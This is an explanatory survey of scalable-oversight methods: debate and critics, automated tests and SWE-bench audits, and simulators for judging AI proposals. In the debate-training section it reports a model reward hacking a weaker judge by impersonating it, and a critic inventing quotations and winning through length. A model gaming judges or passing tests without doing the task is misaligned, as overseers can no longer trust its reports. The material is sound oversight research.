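Early successes came from debates in which the judge lacked the evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. Debate helped both human and AI judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. But the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting the relevant passages. A selector can usually read the whole plan but needs help judging it.

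In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 participants on subjects they knew little about. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. By design, about half the participants began with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

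Participants chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% of the time after it. With a single AI adviser that argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance. Debate helped, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers combined individual judgments by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

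The single adviser had to defend the false statement in half of the sessions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But in ordinary use, a model chooses its own answer and should be wrong less than half the time. Comparing debate with this single adviser may therefore make debate look better than it would in practice.

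Elasky and colleagues removed this handicap. In their experiments, a model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed. A weaker model, which saw the whole problem and the answer, judged whether the answer was correct. The score averaged the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

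| Answers and criticizes | Judges | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge checked for itself, without critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | None | 82% | 31% |
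| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | None | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns cover only verdicts that turned out to be correct. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the critic's objections. These critics helped mainly by getting judges to approve fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's writing instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on a critic, a selector could test on old cases whether the critic is better than the unaided judge and whether the judge works through its objections.

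Almost all the gain came from the critic's first message. Further rounds of argument changed very few verdicts, so one independent critique did about as well as a full debate and used less computation. Elasky and colleagues did not test research plans, and they only hypothesize that the same approach would help there.

Carro and colleagues also got mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

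*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem with debate to its competitive format, which rewards persuasion. In its method, two models that disagree look for the specific point behind their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate.

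The method assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. The analysis considers cases where one model starts with the right answer, but the two may still agree on the wrong one. A weak judge will usually accept whatever they agree on, so the result then depends mainly on the models rather than the judge. The method therefore suits a selector who already trusts the models, but gives little protection to one who doesn't.

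### When the critic learns to win

Debate was originally a way to train AI systems, and training changes how the critic behaves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. Without a critic, the trained model learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or another participant.

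The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and reached 77.3% when training used the real answers.

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them. It often conceded that a solution was right early in training, but rarely did by the end. It pointed out real gaps, but also quibbled about the wording of problems. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Without a length limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting the critic to at most 150 words, which also left it less room to explain a subtle error.

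They could measure all this because the problems had known answers. They expect that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one on tasks without known answers.

### Critics weaker than the generator

A selector may have to rely on a critic less capable than the generator, or may itself be that critic. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, argue that a weak critic can still be useful because it only needs to suggest a helpful direction, such as checking a missing condition, and doesn't have to solve the problem or judge the final answer. In their experiments, a strong model answered a question, a weaker one criticized the answer, and the strong model revised it.

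The gains varied greatly by task. On a test of following detailed instructions, accuracy on one attempt rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On graduate-level science questions, it rose from 50.5% to 52.0%. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a critic that could solve only 40% of them on its own raised the strong model's score from 71.7% to 75%, or two more problems. None of the comparisons had the strong model revise its answer without a critique, so revision alone may account for some of the improvement.

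Misleading critiques made the strong model do worse on science questions. The researchers took critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused them on other attempts at the same questions. With four attempts per question, the model got at least one right 68.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% without critiques. With critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, the figure was 80.3%.

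Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model on the weak critic's comments. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct, and they needed known answers to check correctness. A new research plan has no known answer, so anyone selecting critiques of it would need another way to tell helpful ones from misleading ones.

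## Automated tests and what passing them shows

A critic reads a proposal and gives an opinion, which the selector then has to judge. An automated test runs the proposal, and anyone can repeat it and get the same result. Suppose a selector asks for a function that splits a restaurant bill evenly, to the cent, and the generator proposes this Python code:

```python
def split(total, people):
    share = total // people
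    return [share] * people
```

The symbol `//` divides and rounds down, and the last line returns that share once for each person. To test the function, a developer runs it on a bill of 900 cents for three people and checks that it returns 300, 300 and 300. Every test has the same four parts. Here the *input* is the bill, the *execution* is the run, the *test oracle* (the standard for judging the output) is the answer the developer worked out by hand, and the *verdict* is a pass.

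But the function is wrong. If the bill is 1,000 cents, it returns three shares of 333, which leaves out one cent. A selector who saw only the first verdict would not know this. As Nafis (2026) recalls in *Decided or Open?*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the general point in 1972 that a test can show that a program is wrong, but never that it is right.

### Kinds of test

A corrected version of the function hands out the leftover cents one at a time:

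```python
def split(total, people):
    share, left = divmod(total, people)
    return [share + 1] * left + [share] * (people - left)
```

For 1,000 cents and three people, `divmod` gives a share of 333 with 1 cent left over, so the function returns 334, 333 and 333.

The developer's test on 900 cents is a *unit test*, which checks one small piece of a program on one example. Unit tests are easy to write and read, but each covers only one bill. A developer who thinks first of round numbers will pick the bills that the faulty function gets right.

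A *property-based test* states a rule that every correct output must obey, and the computer generates the inputs. One rule for this function is that the shares must add up to the total. With random bills for three people, the faulty version breaks this rule about two times in three, so testing a hundred bills would almost certainly expose the fault. One rule may not be enough, because a function that charges the first person the whole bill also returns shares that add up to the total. A second rule, that no two shares differ by more than a cent, excludes that function.

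*Mutation testing* checks the tests themselves. A tool inserts a small bug in the code and reruns the tests to see whether any of them fails. Suppose the developer has two unit tests for the corrected function, on 900 and 1,000 cents. If the tool deletes the `+ 1`, the second test fails, so the bug is caught. If the tool changes `share + 1` to `share + left`, both tests still pass, because those bills leave at most one cent over. On a bill of 1,100 cents, however, the altered function returns 368, 368 and 366, which is 2 cents too much. The tests miss this bug even though each of them runs every line of the function. The developer can then add a test with two cents left over.

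A *differential test* runs two versions of a program on the same input and flags any difference in their outputs. Nobody has to work out the answer in advance, which helps when it is hard to calculate by hand. Suppose another proposal gives the spare cent to the last person instead of the first, and returns 333, 333 and 334. A differential test would flag the difference on the first bill with a remainder. But both versions meet the request, which was only to split the bill evenly to the cent. Which one is right depends on something outside the function, such as whether the restaurant's records put the spare cent on the first guest.

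### The oracle problem

A test needs a right answer to compare the program's output with, and researchers call the difficulty of supplying one the *test oracle problem*. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists several sources for the right answer: an expected output already in the project's tests, a new test written from the requirements, a reference program, or a person's judgment. Running more tests covers more behaviour, but it doesn't check whether the expected answers are right.

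Some oracles need very little knowledge, because a program that crashes or corrupts memory is probably faulty whatever its purpose. In an evaluation that Wu, Feng and colleagues describe, a tool that looked only for crashes and memory errors rejected 321 of 427 faulty *patches* (proposed changes to existing code). The tool would have passed the function that loses a cent, because that function never crashes.

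A coding agent can write tests for its own work, but if it misreads the task, the code and the tests may both contain the same mistake. An agent that takes "evenly" to mean that everyone pays exactly the same might write the faulty function and a test that expects three shares of 333 from 1,000 cents, and the test would pass. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns of this risk when the same model context produces both the code and the tests, and does not count the existence of AI-written tests as evidence that code is correct.

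Wu, Feng and colleagues tested two older models on 449 repair tasks. At first, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed a set of AI-written tests, but 50 of these failed other tests that the model had not seen. After the model revised its patches using feedback from the AI-written tests, 251 passed those tests, but 64 of these failed the unseen ones. The number of patches that passed both sets of tests therefore rose by 8, while the number that passed only the AI-written tests rose by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were 9 and 13.

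Agents increasingly include tests in their pull requests. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* that requests with tests tend to be larger and take longer to complete, but are merged at largely similar rates to those without. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a software project, therefore don't seem to give much weight to an agent's own tests, although the larger size of these requests may also count against them.

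### What maintainers thought of code that passed

Much of the evidence on what passing tests shows comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system gets the report and the code from before the developers' fix. Its patch must pass tests that failed on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, as well as *regression tests*, which check that everything else still works. The system sees none of these tests. In 2024 OpenAI had professional developers screen the problems for fairness and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

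In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated whether maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes the benchmark's tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without knowing which were which. Of the AI-written patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR used the 31 that had failed to look for good work that the tests had rejected.

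Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad. METR adjusted for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers would accept on 34% of the problems gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points.

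The Decoder reports that METR also expressed the gap in terms of task length. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person about 50 minutes when tests determined success, and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. These estimates are less stable than the main result.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches passed the tests without properly fixing the reported problem, some fixed it but broke other code, and others worked but were poorly written, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, acceptance barely rose, but many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

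Tests of behaviour can't detect poor code quality, because badly written code can return the same outputs as well-written code. Someone could replace the bill function with 200 lines that treat each number of guests as a separate case, and the new version would pass the same tests.

Whether a project accepts a change is also an imperfect measure of the change's quality. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) looked at AI-written changes meant to tidy code without altering what it does. Projects merged 73.5% of them, but many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks for poor style and likely errors. Often they also removed old warnings.

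METR does not conclude that the models could not satisfy maintainers. Each model made one attempt without feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many complaints about style. The maintainers worked without their projects' usual automated checks and may have recognized some of the human patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure of one half may not hold for models of late 2026. METR saw signs that the gap was widening over time, but these signs mostly disappeared when it compared only models that were the best available when released.

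### More tests, and a question they leave open

Some wrong patches pass because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers edited when they fixed the problem. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's existing tests on 877 patches that three AI systems had written and that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. This exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%.

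The software that runs the tests can also give the wrong verdict. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that SWE-bench's program for reading test results mishandled results that ran over more than one line. Correcting it exposed 64 wrong patches on one subset of the benchmark and 79 on another. Nafis found the opposite error in an archive of results from another benchmark. Models sometimes reproduced the developer's own fix exactly, and those copies should have passed, but the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, compared with 2.5% of another model's copies for the same bugs.

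Other wrong patches pass because nobody thought to test the input that makes them fail. In one task, a plotting library had to handle missing data in two columns. The benchmark's test used data with gaps in both columns, so one patch passed even though it stopped with an error when only one column had a gap. Yu, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write additional tests for cases like this. These tests and the corrected reading of results exposed 345 patches that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes.

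Wang and colleagues looked for such cases with PatchDiff, a differential testing tool. A language model compares each patch with the developer's fix and writes tests that should pass on one and fail on the other. The tool runs each test 20 times on both versions to exclude tests with unstable results. It found differences in 260 of the 877 patches, including 215 that had passed all the developers' tests.

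A patch can differ from the developer's fix and still be correct. The researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches closely. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and could not decide about the other 51.

One wrong patch was for a mathematics library that, under a certain setting, wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The patch stopped these false errors by turning off the check under that setting, so the library also accepted points that really did have imaginary coordinates. Half of the 22 wrong patches, including this one, fixed the reported problem but broke something that had worked before.

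In one undecided case, saving a figure to a file failed because of the canvas, the object that displays the figure. Both the patch and the developer's fix solved this by leaving the canvas out of the file, but only the developer's fix makes the canvas available after someone reloads the figure. The problem report did not specify what should happen after reloading.

PatchDiff's test showed exactly how the two versions of a real program differed, but not which behaviour the users wanted. As with the spare cent, more tests wouldn't have settled that.

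Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the passing patches were incorrect, counting only those they could show to be wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. To narrow that range, someone would have to say what the software is supposed to do.

### Tests from planted bugs and from the request

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used mutation testing to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A language model first wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. It then planted subtle bugs in the developer's fix and wrote more tests to catch the bugs that the tests still missed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or about 20%, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches.

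Writing tests to catch planted bugs helped much more than writing tests to run missed lines of code. The model's initial tests caught wrong patches on 190 of the 500 problems. Tests for the missed lines raised this to 198, and tests for the planted bugs raised it to 251.

In one task, a program had to pass on a database password as text. The original test used the password "secret". Twenty-five patches passed it but failed a strengthened test in which the password was a number. Those patches are faulty only if passwords can be numbers in that program. The strengthened test takes its expected result from the developer's fix, which converts numbers to text, and tests made this way can reject a patch for a harmless difference. Yu, Cao and colleagues found overly strict tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected them before reporting their results.

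In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) based their tests on the task description instead. An AI agent lists the description's requirements and writes a test for each one that the patch might violate. The test counts only if the developer's fix passes it and the patch fails it. Another agent then discards any test of behaviour that the description does not call for. TestJack rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4%) by leading models on five benchmarks. On DeepSWE, a benchmark with tests written by hand to avoid this weakness, it rejected 43.5%.

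In one of these tasks, a music server had to find the image files for each album and store their locations in its database. GPT-5.6-Sol's patch found the files but never created the database column for their locations. The benchmark tested only whether the server found the files.

In another, a library website had to count the notes that it could not move because they conflicted with existing ones. The benchmark's test had exactly one conflict. GPT-5.6-Sol's patch reported one failure however many conflicts there were, so it passed the test without doing the task. Yao and colleagues do not claim that the model intended to cheat, because the description used the phrase "one failure" in an example. Whatever the cause, trying many proposals against the same tests makes a patch like this more likely to turn up.

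The audits of SWE-bench Verified reached quite different totals:

| Audit | Passing patches | Judged wrong | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | About 11% (estimate) | Developers' fixes and tests, then a person's judgment |
| SWE-ABS (Yu, Cao and colleagues) | 11,041 | 19.8% | Developers' fixes, after correcting tests that were too strict |
| TestJack (Yao and colleagues) | 805 | 7.6% | Task descriptions, checked against developers' fixes |

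The table doesn't show which method is most accurate, because the patches came from different AI systems and the methods have different rules for what counts as wrong. SWE-ABS can reject a patch for not doing something the description never mentioned, while TestJack is designed to avoid this.

On three other benchmarks, Yao and colleagues compared tests written before and after seeing an attempt. Tests written from the task alone caught only 13.4% of the attempts that the full audit rejected. When the researchers also audited up to three attempts per task and reran the resulting tests on the rest, the tests caught 72.4%. However, the full audit rejected only about half of the attempts that were rejected this way, partly because unclear task descriptions affected many attempts at once. A selector can therefore learn a lot from tests aimed at a particular proposal, but should check that each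 one tests something they asked for.

All of these audits relied on a developer's fix, which a selector choosing among new proposals does not have. The selector can still run the proposals against each other and investigate any differences before choosing. Agreement is weaker evidence. One DeepSWE task involved a log display with a setting for whether it is "following" the newest entries, but the task description never defined that term. The developer's version counted the display as following only when automatic scrolling was on. All 30 AI attempts counted it as following whenever it was at the end of the log, so comparing them would not have revealed the ambiguity.

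### Tests that reject good work

If a proposal has to pass every test, adding tests can only reduce the number of proposals that get through, and some of the extra rejections may be mistakes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose these 138 because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138.

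In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a patch that solved the problem without a function of that name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description did not specify. One description covered a single problem with a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three problems.

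OpenAI picked problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one. These results are compatible, because the patches that failed a test may have been wrong even if the test would also reject some correct solutions.

A pass on an unfair test can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning contained information about this parameter from the project's later history, so its pass was partly evidence of what it had seen in training.

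OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In July 2026 it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. AI agents supervised by researchers identified 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and human engineers identified 34.1%. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others passed incomplete ones. The human engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

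OpenAI attributes some of these faults to developers having written the tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. A project's existing tests may have the same problem when a selector runs them on AI proposals, so it is worth finding out why a proposal failed before rejecting it.

### Rare states, maintainability and intent

Tests can cover every input that matters for a small function. For example, bills of up to $1,000 split among 2 to 20 people make 1.9 million combinations, and a computer can quickly check that the shares add up to the bill in each one.

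Tests of a busy server can only sample what might happen. If a fault appears at random in a fraction *q* of requests, the chance that *n* test requests trigger it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

A test that sends 1,000 requests has a less than 10% chance of triggering a fault that affects one request in 10,000. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 requests. A developer who suspects a particular fault can need far fewer, because the test can create the conditions that trigger it. For example, the ChatGPT leak of March 2023 required a cancellation between two particular steps, and a test could have forced one at that point. Rare states are therefore hardest to test when nobody has thought of them, whereas a machine-checked proof can cover every input without anyone having to list the inputs.

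Maintainability, or how easily people can change the code later, is a different problem. A program like Pylint can detect some signs that code will be hard to change, but METR's maintainers had to read the patches to judge whether they belonged in the project.

Tests can't establish what a program is meant to do, for a similar reason. Someone has to decide that before a test can check whether the program does it. The selector with two versions of the bill function can run both on every possible bill, but they have to ask whoever wanted the function who should pay the spare cent.

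## Simulating the consequences of a proposal before choosing it

A developer can test two versions of a bill-splitting function on every possible bill because a wrong answer does no harm, but an engineer with three plans for rerouting electricity through a city can't try each one without risking a blackout. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of simulators for AI agents, also notes that a real trial reveals its results only after the action, and that there is often only one system to experiment on. With a simulation, the selector can compare the proposals' predicted results before choosing one.

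Suppose a forecast puts a power line at 108% of its safe load at 6 p.m. tomorrow, and an AI system proposes three plans for relieving it by opening and closing switches elsewhere in the grid. Simulating a plan takes five steps:

1. Start from a state of the world, here tomorrow's forecast supply and demand and the position of every switch.
2. Apply a candidate action, such as opening one switch at 5:30 p.m.
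3. Use a model of the grid to work out how the current divides among the lines that are still connected.
4. Repeat this for each hour to get a predicted path, which is the load on every line through the evening.
5. Condense the path into a display or score that the selector can compare, such as the highest load on any line.

If the plans score 104%, 97% and 92%, the selector can reject the first because it still overloads a line. Without the simulation, the selector would have only three lists of switches, and even an experienced engineer might not see the difference.

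In symbols, a model *M* takes a state *s* and an action *a* and predicts the next state:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = M(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$$

The hats mark predictions. After the first step, the model works from its own previous prediction, not from the real world.

### Copies, engineering models and learned models

The simplest simulator is a copy of the real thing. Before a risky change to a database, an administrator can do a *dry run* by making the change on last night's backup and seeing what breaks. In *RestoreBench* (2026), AI agents repair a power grid whose flow calculation no longer reaches an answer, and an agent can preview a corrective move on an isolated copy of the grid. The grid is itself simulated, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. A copied database is less faithful because it has the right data but no customers using it. The ChatGPT leak of March 2023, for example, became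 visible after a spike in cancelled requests, so a copy of the server with no users would probably not have revealed it.

Engineers can also write down the rules that a system follows. Fully calculating the flows in a power grid takes a lot of computation, so planners often use a simplified version called DC power flow, which ignores differences in voltage. In a report, NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, judges the simplified version good enough for relieving overloaded lines and finds that tools based on the fuller AC calculation are still too slow for same-day or day-ahead planning. An engineer short of time may therefore see which plans overload a line, but not which ones push the voltage too low.

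A learned *world model* is a neural network trained on recordings of what happened after each action to predict the next camera image, web page or reply. It needs no hand-written rules, which helps where such rules are hard to write. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) notes that physics simulators have trouble with soft objects and people, and that making a simulated scene look real can take months. But a learned model may be unreliable at predicting events that are rare in its recordings.

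### How errors build up

If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 20 steps in a row right is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an 82% chance of predicting 20 steps without an error and a 37% chance of predicting 100. A selector who wants a 90% chance of getting all 20 steps right needs a model that is about 99.5% accurate per step.

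A mistake in a simulation may not affect anything later, as when a model predicts the wrong colour for a button, but it can also make the next mistake more likely. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in predicted video. A video model usually trains on real frames, but in a simulation it has to continue from frames it generated itself. Small flaws in those frames are unlike anything in its training, so they lead to larger ones. Jeon and colleagues reduce the problem by training their model partly on its own imperfect frames.

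Predictions in text have the same difficulty. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys *text world models*, which predict in words what a website, a computer or a person will do next. Models trained for this predict single steps of some simple text games with about 99% accuracy, but they do markedly worse on an online shopping site, where far more can happen.

The survey also describes the *consistency ratio*, which is the share of action sequences successful in the simulation that also succeed in reality. This is close to what a selector needs to know, because they will act on a plan that looked good in the simulation. The ratio stays high in the simple games and falls in open-ended settings.

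A selector can still choose well when some steps of the simulation are wrong. For example, if a simulator makes all three switching plans look 5 points worse than they are, the best plan still comes first.

### Testing robots in predicted video

Researchers have checked this most directly with robots. The proposals are *policies*, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements, and the selector is a team choosing among them. Testing each policy takes hundreds of trials, and a bad policy can break things.

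A Google DeepMind team adapted Veo, a video-generation model, to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see after each movement. The robot's control policy chooses its next movement from the predicted images, then Veo predicts the images that would follow. This repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot did the task. The team compared eight policies on 80 combinations of a scene and an instruction, such as to put grapes into one compartment of a box. Across this and later experiments, the team ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

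Veo ranked the policies accurately, but it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. The team then edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that background toys would matter least and that handling an unfamiliar object would be hardest. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana.

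The team also looked for dangerous behaviour in edited scenes, such as one with a sharp knife on the table, and reproduced some of the predicted hazards on real robots. These examples show that the simulator can reveal real hazards, but not how many it misses.

Jeon and colleagues compared RoboWorld with RoboArena, a public ranking based on real robots. They started from the first images of RoboArena's trials and ran eight policies in predicted video, for 4,186 runs of 30 seconds each. An AI judge scored each run from 0 to 5. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real ranking, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The comparison took 100 hours of computation on a high-end chip.

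That figure describes averages over hundreds of runs per policy, and the correlation was lower with fewer runs, so it doesn't show that the simulator can predict the outcome of a single attempt. The scoring also had to allow for the simulator's mistakes. Sometimes an object vanished from the video after a policy had picked it up, and a judge limited to "success" or "failure" would have counted this as the policy's failure. The 0-to-5 scale gave credit for progress made before the object disappeared.

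A simulator can also make a policy look better than it is. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that most recordings of robots show successful attempts, so a video model trained on them has few examples of missed grasps. When the gripper closes on empty air, the model may show the object rising anyway. The researchers tested this by altering recorded movements so that some of them would fail. People found a fault in how the robot and objects interacted in 48% of their model's videos before it was trained on such cases, and in 6% afterwards. For four earlier simulators, the figure ranged from 7.5% to 54%.

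Li, Li and colleagues then had world models predict the results of 240 attempts by four policies at three two-handed tasks. A baseline simulator's predicted success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.1 for DreamTrue. The correct answers came from a conventional physics simulator rather than real robots, so this test measures how well one simulator matches another.

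The baseline overestimated weak policies more than strong ones, which makes the differences between policies look smaller than they are. According to the line that best fits its results, a policy that always fails would appear to succeed 9% of the time, while one that succeeds 80% of the time would appear to succeed 82% of the time. A team may still be able to find the best policy, but it can misjudge whether any policy is good enough with either simulator, because Veo's predictions were too low and the baseline's were too high.

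### Why a simulator can predict success but not safety

All of these comparisons measure whether the robot did its task. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether the robot did it safely. The benchmark has 200 household tasks for a robot arm, each with rules separate from the goal. For example, the robot may have to take a cup from a crowded table without toppling anything, or close a jar before lifting it. A program checks every step of the physics simulation and reports any broken rule.

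A selector who looked only at task success would miss safety violations. Among the four policies trained on these tasks, 6% to 21% of successful runs broke a safety rule. Two policies had almost the same success rate, 32.0% and 31.8%, but their violation rates differed by six percentage points. The overall safety rate can also mislead. Policies without this training looked safe in 78% to 83% of runs, but in half to four-fifths of those runs the robot never touched any objects.

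To check whether the simulation matched reality, Peng and colleagues tested the three strongest policies on two kinds of task, getting an object out of clutter and opening a drawer, in both ordinary and altered scenes. They ran each of the 12 combinations 30 times in simulation and 30 times on a physical robot.

| Measure | Correlation between simulated and physical rates | Range compatible with 12 comparisons |
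|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.91 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| Success without a violation | 0.88 | 0.62 to 0.97 |
| Safety violations | 0.09 | −0.51 to 0.63 |

The last column is a standard 95% estimate that treats the comparisons as independent. It shows that the low correlation for violations is uncertain and that a moderate relationship could exist. But a selector has no good reason to rely on one, because the simulation indicated that one policy was more dangerous than another in six cases, and the results on the physical robot matched in only two.

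The middle row could easily mislead readers. A policy has to succeed before it can succeed safely, so a simulator that predicts success well will usually predict the combined measure well too, even if it can't predict safety.

One likely reason for the difference is that violations depend on finer details. Suppose a simulator misplaces the robot's hand by one centimetre. This hardly ever changes whether the robot manages to put a cup somewhere on a wide tray, but if the arm passes half a centimetre from a glass on the way, the same error determines whether the glass falls. Small errors in friction, weight or the shape of a handle can matter in the same way.

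A simulator also can't rank policies on a measure that hardly varies in simulation. In the main simulated tests, no policy broke a rule on the clutter tasks. If that was also true in the matched scenes, half of the simulated violation rates were zero, whatever the physical robot did.

Some of the mismatch may come from how the experiment was done. The physical scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones, and a person judged safety on the real robot, while a program judged it in the simulation. Peng and colleagues consider the comparison an initial study.

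The simulation was still useful for finding out what could go wrong. One policy knocked over an object before opening the drawer, both in the simulation and on the real robot. An engineer who saw the simulated video would know to look for this, but not how often to expect it. Proving a plan safe according to a world model would have the same difficulty, because the proof would be only as good as the model's treatment of the hazard.

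### Previews of websites and software

An AI agent that uses a computer can preview its actions in a similar way. Suppose it has to change the date of a hotel booking and sees three buttons that might do it. A text world model predicts the page that would follow each click, and a scoring rule picks the best result before the agent clicks anything. Li, Wang and colleagues also describe systems that use the prediction to block an action that looks harmful, or to request new options when the first set is poor.

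The same idea can help with code. In one system in the survey, a model predicts the test report for each proposed patch, and the agent runs the real tests only on the most promising one. This saves time, but a selector who sees "all tests passed" needs to know whether the agent ran the tests or the model only predicted the result.

Li, Wang and colleagues report that when language models simulated a company's internal systems, they often failed to predict side effects that spread from one system to another. This weakness matters a great deal for revealing hidden attributes, because a person can usually guess the immediate result of clicking "delete account" and needs a preview mainly for the consequences elsewhere, such as an invoice that no longer has an owner.

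Even a perfect simulator may not help an AI agent choose an action. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on four kinds of task, including crossing a frozen lake without falling in and moving objects with a robot arm. Before acting, an agent could try a move in an exact copy of its environment, so the previews were always right.

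| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Attempts in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | Almost 100% |
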